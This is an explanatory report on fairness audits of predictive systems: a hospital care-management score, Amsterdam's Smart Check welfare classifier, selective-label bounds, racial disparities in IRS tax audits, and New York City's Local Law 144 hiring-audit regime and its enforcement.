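The manufacturer repeated the original audit on 3,695,943 patients and confirmed its finding. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The auditors and the company then replaced cost with an index that combined predicted cost and health, but kept the same data and training method. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

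*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) reanalysed the care-management data to isolate the effect of the label. It compared two models of the same kind, one trained on cost and the other on the number of chronic conditions. Training on conditions instead of cost reduced the gap by 0.47 conditions (interval 0.35 to 0.58), in a population where patients averaged 1.35 conditions. The reduction was 0.36 within a subgroup that the audit's search had identified by hypertension. No subgroup the search found had a significant error under the model trained on conditions. However, the study evaluated both models against recorded conditions, so it would not detect whether doctors had diagnosed one group less often.

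Another problem with using cost as the outcome is that the scheme can change it. If extra nursing keeps a patient out of hospital, the records show low costs, and a model trained on them may learn that similar people don't need the scheme. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) argues that the right target is the cost a patient would have had without enrolling. Only about 0.9 percent of the records it used came from enrolled patients, so the problem affects few labels, but those labels belong to the kind of patient the score is supposed to find.

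Even a perfect measure of need might select the wrong people. Hospitals want to help the patients who will benefit most, who are usually assumed to be the sickest. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* found that Medicaid patients made meaningfully fewer visits for acute care when staff chose whom to contact by predicted benefit instead of predicted risk. Ranking by risk tended to pick people with several chronic conditions who were already often in hospital, while ranking by benefit found more people with a new diagnosis, a refused insurance claim or a new social need, whom a nurse's call might still help. This was a cohort study, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the result. If the result holds up, the number of chronic conditions, which was used to show the fault in the cost label, is itself only a proxy for how much a patient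 would benefit.

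## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare check

The hospital score's developers had cost data for every patient, even if cost was the wrong thing to predict. A welfare office, however, learns whether an application was wrong only if somebody investigates it. Amsterdam ran into this problem with Smart Check, a classifier meant to decide which social assistance applications to investigate. The city tested Smart Check for bias and corrected the bias it found, but when the city tried it on real applicants in 2023, it was biased in the opposite direction.

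Amsterdam had reason to be careful because a national program for spotting childcare-benefit fraud had led to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The Dutch government resigned over it in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city consulted academics, a consulting firm and a council of benefit recipients, and gave journalists its code on request. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the journalists instead wrote tests for city staff to run on the real data, and received only the totals.

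### The model and its labels

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and may pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was to take over the first screening, and the city hoped it would lead to fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding a problem. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, says that one employee would check each flagged application, another would investigate and a third would decide.

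The program was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each input raised or lowered a score. It used 15 inputs, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender and nationality, and postcodes, which can act as proxies. They dropped age after the recipients' council objected. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

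The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The label was "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted that staff interpreted it subjectively. An investigation could end in a rejection, a smaller benefit or a corrected form, so someone had to judge which problems were serious enough to count. More than half of the training cases had a positive label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of the beneficiary population.

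### Who the first version disadvantaged

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

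The base rates can be calculated from these figures. The model wrongly flagged 137 out of 1,000 Dutch applicants. Those 137 were 25.86 percent of the Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, so there were about 530 such people. The applications of the other 470 deserved investigation, a base rate of about 47 percent. The same calculation for non-Dutch applicants gives 597 out of 1,000, or about 60 percent. Rates this high suggest that the figures describe people whom caseworkers had already picked out, rather than applicants in general.

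Non-Dutch applicants were at a disadvantage on three of the four measures. Among people with nothing to investigate, non-Dutch applicants were 1.7 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be flagged. But the false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, so a flag against one of them was more likely to be a mistake. The model also missed a larger share of the Dutch applications that deserved investigation (56 percent, against 41 percent for non-Dutch applications). A miss spares the applicant an investigation, but it can leave them with a debt if the city later reclaims the money.

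This is the same conflict as in the COMPAS dispute. In Chouldechova's equation, the differences in the reliability of flags and in missed cases almost exactly cancel out here, so nearly all of the gap in false positive rates comes from the difference in base rates. Whether the gap was unfair depends partly on whether the base rates were right, and they were based on the judgement of the staff who investigated.

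A modest amount of label bias would be enough to close the gap in false discovery rates. Of the 530 flags per 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 354 counted as correct. Suppose investigators had wrongly confirmed one in ten of those, and had made no such mistakes about Dutch applicants. Wrong flags would rise from 177 to 212, and the false discovery rate to 40 percent, about the same as for Dutch applicants. With any more bias than that, non-Dutch applicants would be worse off on all four measures.

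### Sharing out the wrongful investigations

The city chose to equalise the second row of the table, the number of wrongly flagged people as a share of each whole group. Officials chose this measure because needless investigations do harm, and they wanted every group to bear an equal part of that burden. They thought the false discovery rate measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

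This standard is weak because it can be met while false positive rates remain unequal. The share of a group that is wrongly flagged equals the group's false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group with nothing to investigate. If the city had cut the non-Dutch share to 13.7 percent, there would have been 137 wrong flags among only 403 non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, a false positive rate of 34 percent, compared with 26 percent for Dutch applicants. The same share of each group would have been wrongly flagged, but a non-Dutch applicant who had done everything correctly would still have been more likely to face an investigation than a Dutch applicant who had done the same.

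However, the standard is easier to calculate than the false positive rate. An auditor only has to investigate the flagged applications and count everyone in each group, while the false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the unflagged applications were in order.

### Reweighting the training data

The city tested the first version of the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's chosen measure, the model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

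The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a classifier. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted for more than others. They gave more weight to Western applicants labelled investigation-worthy and to non-Western applicants who were not, and less weight to everyone else. A common formula divides the number of cases there would be if nationality and label were unrelated by the actual number. Here is how it would work on 1,000 imaginary cases:

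| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Western, investigation-worthy | 282 | 1.11 | 313 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 318 | 0.90 | 287 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 240 | 0.87 | 209 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 160 | 1.20 | 191 |

Before weighting, 47 percent of the Western cases and 60 percent of the non-Western cases were labelled investigation-worthy. After weighting, the share is 52 percent in both groups, so an input that merely indicates nationality no longer helps the model predict the label. Inputs that predict problems within each group are still useful. The method removes the whole difference between the groups' labels, whether it came from prejudice or from real differences in the applications.

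On the test data, the correction made the share of wrong flags almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look.

However, the gap in false discovery rates grew. Flags against non-Dutch applicants had already been more reliable than those against Dutch applicants. When a model flags fewer people in a group, it tends to keep the clearest cases, which makes that group's flags even more reliable. Lighthouse Reports describes such a trade-off as mathematically guaranteed, which is too strong, because better information could narrow both gaps without contradicting the impossibility results.

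Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting also increased that difference. Perhaps the model relied less on inputs linked to nationality and more on inputs linked to having children. The city later said that its bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, had warned officials of this kind of problem. He wrote that correcting for migration background would not guarantee fairness to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular postcodes.

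### The pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

Accounts of the model's accuracy differ. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly led to more investigations and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city's project page on openresearch.amsterdam says the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The disagreement is hard to resolve because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

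Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project in November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. Some team members had wanted another year of testing. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the journalists that stopping was also a decision to go back to caseworkers, whose screening the city's own analysis had found biased. Amsterdam promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but postponed it several times.

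### Why the bias may have reversed

The threshold is the best explanation for the excess of flags. More than half of the model's training cases were positive, so its scores were too high for ordinary applicants. Suppose exactly half of the training cases were positive, 7 percent of real applications deserve investigation, and the two sets differ in no other way. An application that scores 0.56 then has only about a 9 percent chance of deserving investigation. Lighthouse Reports points out that the city could easily have raised the threshold.

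A poor threshold may have contributed to the bias changing direction, though it doesn't obviously explain the change. In the British face-search test, the threshold determined whether Asian men or Asian women had more false positives. Reweighting changed Smart Check's scores, so a threshold of 0.56 may have fallen at a different point in each group's score distribution than before.

The applicants may have changed too. The earlier test used applications from a period with pandemic restrictions, and people who applied in mid-2023 may have had different finances and housing. If the gap between nationalities was already smaller among these later applicants, a correction designed for the earlier gap would have gone too far.

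Overcorrection for nationality is a weaker explanation for the reversal between men and women. The city had not tried to correct for sex, and men remained at a disadvantage on the earlier data after the reweighting. Something that changed between the test and the pilot probably affected both comparisons.

The reversals by sex and by nationality could have been due to chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. Women would be 22 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from −0.8 to 5.3 percentage points. The city would have needed about 3,200 people of each sex for a good chance of detecting a gap of that size. If the model wrongly flagged twice as many people of each sex, 1,600 applications would be just enough for the difference to be statistically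 significant by the usual test. The two reversals are also not independent evidence, because they come from the same applications.

Inconsistent labels are another possible explanation. A flag counted as wrong if staff decided that the application didn't deserve investigation. In the pilot, women and Dutch nationals had more wrong flags, as they had when caseworkers did the screening. Both methods would show this pattern if staff were more willing to clear these applicants after a closer look. But staff also judged the flags in the earlier test, which showed the opposite pattern, so their standards would have to have changed between the two. That may have happened, since the earlier checks had no consequences for applicants and the pilot's did.

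The city could have tested this explanation by having two investigators label the same applications independently, without seeing the applicant's sex or nationality where possible. It could also have scored the pilot applications with the original model, to separate a change in the model from a change in the applicants. But the original model would have flagged some applications that the new version passed, and investigators would not have looked into most of those.

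The records add some uncertainty. When the city reran parts of its analysis for the journalists, it could not reproduce its original division into training and test data. Its figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall findings were the same.

### What investigated cases can hide or invent

The missing outcomes are an example of selective labels. Suppose a program screens 1,000 applications from each of two groups, and 100 in each group contain a serious error. Investigators look only at the applications the program flags.

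| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious error, flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Serious error, not flagged | 20 | 60 |
| In order, flagged | 80 | 40 |
| In order, not flagged | 820 | 860 |
| False discovery rate | 50% | 50% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 60% |

The investigators find that half of the flags are wrong in each group, which looks fair, but they can't see that the program misses three times as many errors in group B. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that equal results among people with known outcomes don't guarantee equal results overall. The test also can't measure equal opportunity. If outcomes are known only for flagged people, every known error was flagged, so the measured false negative rate is always zero for every group.

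Selective labels can also make error rates appear to differ between groups when they don't. Suppose groups A and B each have 900 applications that are in order, and a new program wrongly flags 90 of them in each group, a false positive rate of 10 percent. The city tests the program on past investigations, which covered 90 of the 900 applications in each group. Caseworkers chose group A's cases at random, so the program flags about 9 of those 90. In group B they investigated only people with unusual assets or several addresses, which the program also treats as warning signs, and it flags 45 of the 90. The measured false positive rate is therefore about 10 percent for group A and 50 percent for group B.

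Something similar may have inflated the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in Amsterdam. If caseworkers needed stronger grounds to investigate a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one, the model would have rated the non-Dutch applicants they did investigate as more suspicious, even when nothing was wrong. Caseworkers wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants less often, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

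Police searches raise the same difficulty. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) modelled both whom officers searched after a stop and what they found. In otherwise similar circumstances, officers were more likely to search Black people than white people, but about equally likely to find contraband when they searched someone from either group. Looking only at search results would therefore have missed the racial difference in who was searched.

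### Estimating the missing outcomes

An auditor who can't investigate anyone else can still calculate bounds, as Fogliato and colleagues did for COMPAS. In the table above, group A's false negative rate could be anywhere from 0 to 91 percent, depending on how many of its 840 unflagged applications contain serious errors. Assuming that at most one in ten unflagged applications has a serious error narrows the possibilities:

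| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False positive rate | 8.7% to 9.6% | 4.2% to 4.6% |
| False negative rate | 0% to 51% | 0% to 70% |

The assumption is enough to show that people in group A with nothing to investigate are about twice as likely to be flagged. The false negative rates remain almost unknown, because a few dozen undiscovered errors would barely change the count of 900 correct applications but would greatly change the count of 100 faulty ones.

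In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) use bounds to check whether a better program exists. They measure accuracy by the share of correct decisions and fairness by equal selection rates. If no possible set of missing outcomes would make the current program one of the best available compromises between accuracy and fairness, they can construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

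A tempting alternative is to have a second model predict the missing outcomes and treat its predictions as real. Valdrighi and colleagues show how this distorts the apparent difference between two groups' base rates:

measured gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀),

where r is the share of a group without known outcomes, and ε is the average prediction minus the average true outcome among those people. Suppose the second model predicts that 5 percent of unflagged applications in both groups contain errors. The true figures are 2.4 percent in group A and 6.5 percent in group B. The estimated base rates become 12.2 and 8.6 percent, though both are really 10 percent. The gap in false negative rates, meanwhile, shrinks from 40 percentage points to 19. A prediction that sounds even-handed thus invents one disparity and hides half of another.

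Inverse-probability weighting uses only real outcomes. If caseworkers investigate one in twenty applicants of a certain kind, each applicant investigated counts as twenty. Liu and colleagues show that this kind of weighting can recover the true figures if selection is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded characteristics, and if everyone has some chance of being selected. The first condition can fail when a caseworker acts on a hunch from a conversation, and the second fails under a fixed threshold because applications that score below it are never investigated.

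Investigating a random sample of unflagged applications meets both conditions. It also subjects people to an intrusive check without grounds for suspicion, which is the harm Amsterdam was trying to reduce. A milder version, based on the city's first test, would have staff re-examine old applications without consequences for the applicants, but investigators may find less if they can't ask for new documents.

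### Random audits of US taxpayers

The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), already examines a random sample of tax returns almost line by line each year to find out how much tax people underpay. Most of its audits, though, target returns that look suspicious. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) combined 780,627 ordinary audits of returns for 2014 with 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and addresses.

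They found that Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Most of the disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and moderate incomes. By the lower estimate, the IRS audited 3.00 percent of Black claimants and 1.04 percent of other claimants. The IRS selects most of these returns for audit automatically and doesn't use race to choose them.

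Black claimants tended to underpay by more, but they were more likely to be audited even when compared with other claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts. Ordinary audits can't show this because they cover only returns the IRS already suspected, so the researchers used the random audits to estimate how many claimants of each race had underpaid by a given amount. They then compared that estimate with how many of those claimants the IRS had audited.

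The researchers then treated the randomly audited claimants as a miniature population in which they knew what an audit of each return would find. They ranked the returns in several ways and selected the top 1.45 percent, the real audit rate for EITC claimants.

| Returns ranked by | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| True total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% |
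| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |

The disparity depends mainly on what the IRS looks for. Its main selection program for EITC claimants targets people who overclaim credits, often for a child who doesn't qualify, and these mistakes were more common among Black claimants. The largest underpayments came mostly from people who hid business income, and these people were disproportionately non-Black. As with the hospital score, changing the target would reverse or greatly reduce the disparity, even if the predictions were no more accurate.

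Prediction errors made the disparity worse. Even a perfect ranking by overclaimed credits would audit Black claimants at a rate 1.08 percentage points higher than other claimants, and the researchers' own prediction model raised this gap to 1.75 points. The model's false positive rate was 2.2 percent for Black claimants and 0.9 percent for others, and its false negative rate was 72 percent for Black claimants and 82 percent for others. A false positive here is a return that the model selected but a perfect ranking would not have. It may still contain an underpayment, as 89 percent of all the returns the model selected did. Estimating the false negative rates required random audits.

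These errors may come partly from the birth certificates that the IRS uses to check whether a claimant is related to a child. The father was missing from 53.6 percent of the certificates for children claimed by Black taxpayers, compared with 36.9 percent for children claimed by other taxpayers. A father who is entitled to claim his child may therefore look suspicious.

The model only imitates the IRS's confidential system, so the real error rates may differ. The random audits can also miss some underpayment. If they missed more of it for one race than another, the comparison would be distorted, though Elzayn and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter much for EITC claimants.

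Changing the target would be expensive. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns, and ranking returns by total underpayment would select mostly the more expensive kind. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the extra underpayment found would far exceed the extra cost, but the IRS might have to audit fewer people while it trained or hired staff.

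The IRS acknowledged the racial disparity in May 2023. TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspectors, found that the agency had begun to audit fewer EITC claimants and was testing two new selection models but had no results yet.

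## New York City's hiring audits, which measure no errors

Amsterdam chose to test its welfare classifier for bias, but New York City requires bias audits when employers use software to choose among job applicants. The requirement comes from Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023 and was the first law in the world to demand such audits of commercial algorithms. The audits measure selection-rate parity as a ratio, comparing how often a tool selects people from each group, but they do not measure whether it selected the right people.

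### What the law requires

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. Whether a tool counts depends on how the employer uses it, so two employers with the same software can have different duties. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

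An independent auditor must assess the tool every year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool at least 10 business days before using it. Employers must also explain how to request an alternative, but the rule doesn't require them to provide one, although DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to opt out.

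The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group.

The calculation covers sex, race or ethnicity, and every combination of the two. These figures come from the rule's own example, which has 2,571 applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
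| All men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
| All women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.98 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

The law sets no minimum ratio, but most readers apply the four-fifths rule, a federal guideline that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact on a group, though not as proof of discrimination. Only the last group in the table falls below 0.8. It has 17 women, and selecting one more of them would have raised its ratio to 0.90. The gap between these women and white men could easily be due to chance, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −13 to 35 percentage points. Black men pass the four-fifths rule even though the gap between them and white men, with an interval from 2 to 18 points, probably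 isn't due to chance. An auditor may also leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, which here would remove the only ratio below 0.8.

Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median, even if the employer uses a much higher threshold. Suppose 1,000 people apply, half from each of two groups, and 250 in each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of them come from one group, the ratio at the employer's threshold is 0.25.

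### Why the ratio can't stand in for error rates

Suppose an auditor knew which applicants were qualified. A false negative is then a qualified person the tool rejects, and a false positive is an unqualified person it selects. Here are two imaginary tools, each with 1,000 applicants per group:

| | First tool, group A | First tool, group B | Second tool, group A | Second tool, group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
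| Qualified | 400 | 400 | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and selected | 280 | 160 | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified and selected | 20 | 140 | 50 | 80 |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| False negative rate | 30% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 3% | 23% | 10% | 10% |

The first tool has a perfect impact ratio, yet it rejects qualified people in group B twice as often as in group A. The second satisfies equalized odds, but its impact ratio is far below 0.8 because a smaller share of group B's applicants are qualified. A low ratio can still result from a real problem, such as a definition of "qualified" that has little to do with the job, but an auditor can't tell from the ratio alone whether the cause is such a problem or a difference in who applied.

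Employers rarely have the labels they need to measure a hiring tool's errors. One vacancy may attract hundreds of applicants, and employers find out how well someone works only after hiring them, so rejected applicants have no label. The labels employers do have are often managers' ratings, which may carry the same prejudices as the tool. The city's rule requires data on whom the tool assessed and how it assessed them, but not on how they later performed.

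Interviewing a random sample of the people the tool rejected would supply some of the missing labels, as random checks would for hospital records and welfare applications. An unnecessary job interview does far less harm than an unnecessary welfare investigation.

### Searching for the audits

The city keeps no central collection of audits, so researchers had to look for them. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a dedicated job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

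These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer had stopped using its tools for New York jobs, and another posted an audit with a disclaimer that its software wasn't covered.

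For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for over a year and found 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. About 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had posted a report, while more than 98 percent used applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report. Such software doesn't always meet the legal definition, so this comparison doesn't show the rate of violations.

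Wright and colleagues found only nine impact ratios below 0.8 among 386, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one in 53 percent of audits. Both figures can be true because an audit contains many ratios. If each of 30 ratios has a 2.3 percent chance of falling below 0.8, the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent. Auditors also departed from the formula. More than half of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the comparison is with the group that has the highest selection rate.

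### Enforcement

Employers can face penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city department's first two years of enforcement and called that enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper, the comptroller's office made test calls about hiring tools to the city's complaint line, and three-quarters of them never reached the department. The department had checked the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

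Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by academics and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the check couldn't catch an employer that had posted nothing. This is another instance of the selective-labels problem. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits.) The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about. Wright and colleagues had thought that the law didn't give the department the power to do so, but the comptroller concluded that it did.

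The law remains in force, and the department has since become more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports that the department has a larger budget and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. The firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

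Many applicants don't state their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83 percent of audits lacked this information for some applicants, and in several audits, far more applicants had missing information than had it recorded. The rule only requires the auditor to report how many people the calculation leaves out.

An auditor can work out how much the missing people might matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and x applicants are unknown, Gerchick and colleagues give these limits:

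s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x).

If all 250 unknown applicants in the city's example were Black men, the selection rate for Black men could be anywhere from 20 to 72 percent. With white men's rate held fixed, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.38 to 1.39. On this assumption, 70 percent of the ratios in the published audits could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues also tried a less extreme assumption, dividing the unknown applicants among groups in the same proportions as the known ones. The share that could be below 0.8 then fell to 28 percent. In the city's example, the impact ratio for Black men could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.90.

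Reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected would also help. If the tool selected 120 of the 250, the widest range for Black men would shrink to between 0.51 and 1.19, without any assumption about who the unknown applicants were.

Auditors in lending and insurance often infer race instead. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines a surname s with a place of residence g to estimate the probability that someone belongs to racial group r:

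P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′),

where the sum covers all racial groups r′. Suppose 60 percent of people with a surname are Black and 40 percent are white, and a neighbourhood contains 1 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 4 in 10,000 of its white ones. The probability that a resident with that surname is Black is 0.6 × 1 ÷ (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4), or 27 percent. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which fails when relatives live near one another.

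*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* tested a version that also uses first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. That version labelled 65 percent of Black voters as Black and 32 percent as white. The paper's accuracy figure of 73.9 percent is the share of people labelled Black who were Black. Mistakes like these can raise a tool's measured ratio above four-fifths. Suppose a tool selects 50 percent of white applicants and 36 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.72. If an auditor mislabelled Black and white applicants as often as in North Carolina, and the mistakes were unrelated to selection, the measured rates would be about 48 and 39 percent, a ratio of 0.81.

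When mistakes in inferring race are related to the outcome, the measured gap can grow instead. In the same data, estimated car-insurance premiums for Black and white voters differed by $2.66 a month, but by $3.42 when measured with inferred race. Mixing up the groups would by itself have shrunk the difference to $1.71. Premiums varied by postcode and the method for inferring race also used addresses, so it probably labelled too many people in areas with high premiums as Black. *STRATA* (2025) cites research in which such errors distorted gaps in small-business loan approvals by up to 43 percent.

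The problem remains if an audit uses the probabilities themselves instead of assigning each person to one group. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) shows that the standard estimates are biased unless race makes no difference to the outcome among people with the same surname, address and other recorded characteristics. In hiring, that would mean assuming that some of the discrimination an audit is looking for doesn't exist. One correction assumes instead that surnames don't affect the outcome once race and address are taken into account, but the name itself might affect the output of a tool that reads CVs.

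A more cautious approach is to report a range, as *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) proposes. Suppose 70 percent of the applicants with a certain surname and address are Black, and the tool selects 40 percent of the whole group. The selection rate for the Black applicants could be anywhere from 14 to 57 percent. If 99 percent were Black, the rate would be between 39.4 and 40.4 percent. The range is therefore useful only where names and addresses identify race almost perfectly. The US tax-audit study also gave its racial disparity as a range.

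### Audits that the employer can shape

The employer or its software supplier usually pays for the audit and provides the data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that the city's rule leaves open how auditors get access to a tool, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. Auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) worried that this freedom would let bad actors pick favourable results. Researchers call the practice "D-hacking" (discrimination-hacking), after p-hacking, the scientific malpractice of running analyses until one gives the desired p-value.

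An employer can make a tool look less biased by publishing only the best of several results, even if every sample is properly drawn. Suppose a tool selects 40 percent of one group and 30 percent of another, a true ratio of 0.75. In a random sample of 200 people from each group, the measured ratio will be above 0.8 about a third of the time. An employer that commissioned five such samples and published the best would have roughly an 85 percent chance of showing a ratio above 0.8.

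Choosing who goes into the sample is even more effective. The second tool in the earlier table had a ratio of 0.53 because only 200 of group B's 1,000 applicants were qualified. On a test set with 500 qualified people in each group, the same tool would have a ratio of 1.00. The rule allows invented or specially collected test data if there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16 percent of the reports they located used such data. One report used applicant scores from a random number generator, which would make any tool look fair. Another had exactly equal selection rates for every group.

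An audit that uses real data can also miss a problem, because employers that use the same tool may pool their records. For example, an employer might have 500 applicants, half from each group, and settings that select 40 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B, a ratio of 0.5. If its records are pooled with those of 9,500 other applicants, also evenly divided, and the tool selects 40 percent of each group among them, the pooled ratio is 0.975. Gerchick and colleagues found seemingly identical results in audits posted by several employers, and often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained.

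The published defences mostly limit what the audited firm can choose. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool. They want the agency to keep every version public, because some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They also want auditors to report disparities at every score threshold, explain how they filtered and combined the data, and run their own tests on the tool. An auditor with that access could use the bias probes described earlier, which can work even if some answers are falsified. Even with all these measures, an employer could still decide that the law doesn't apply to it.

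### Duties in Europe and the change in federal policy

Some other governments regulate hiring software without requiring a public impact ratio. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 and requires employers to give notice. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes hiring software as high-risk and puts most of the duties on its developer. The developer must examine the data used to train, validate and test the system for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The instructions for employers must also state, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups. That comes closer to an error audit than anything in New York's law, but the Act prescribes no measure of error. A developer without good labels would also face the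 same difficulty as an employer.

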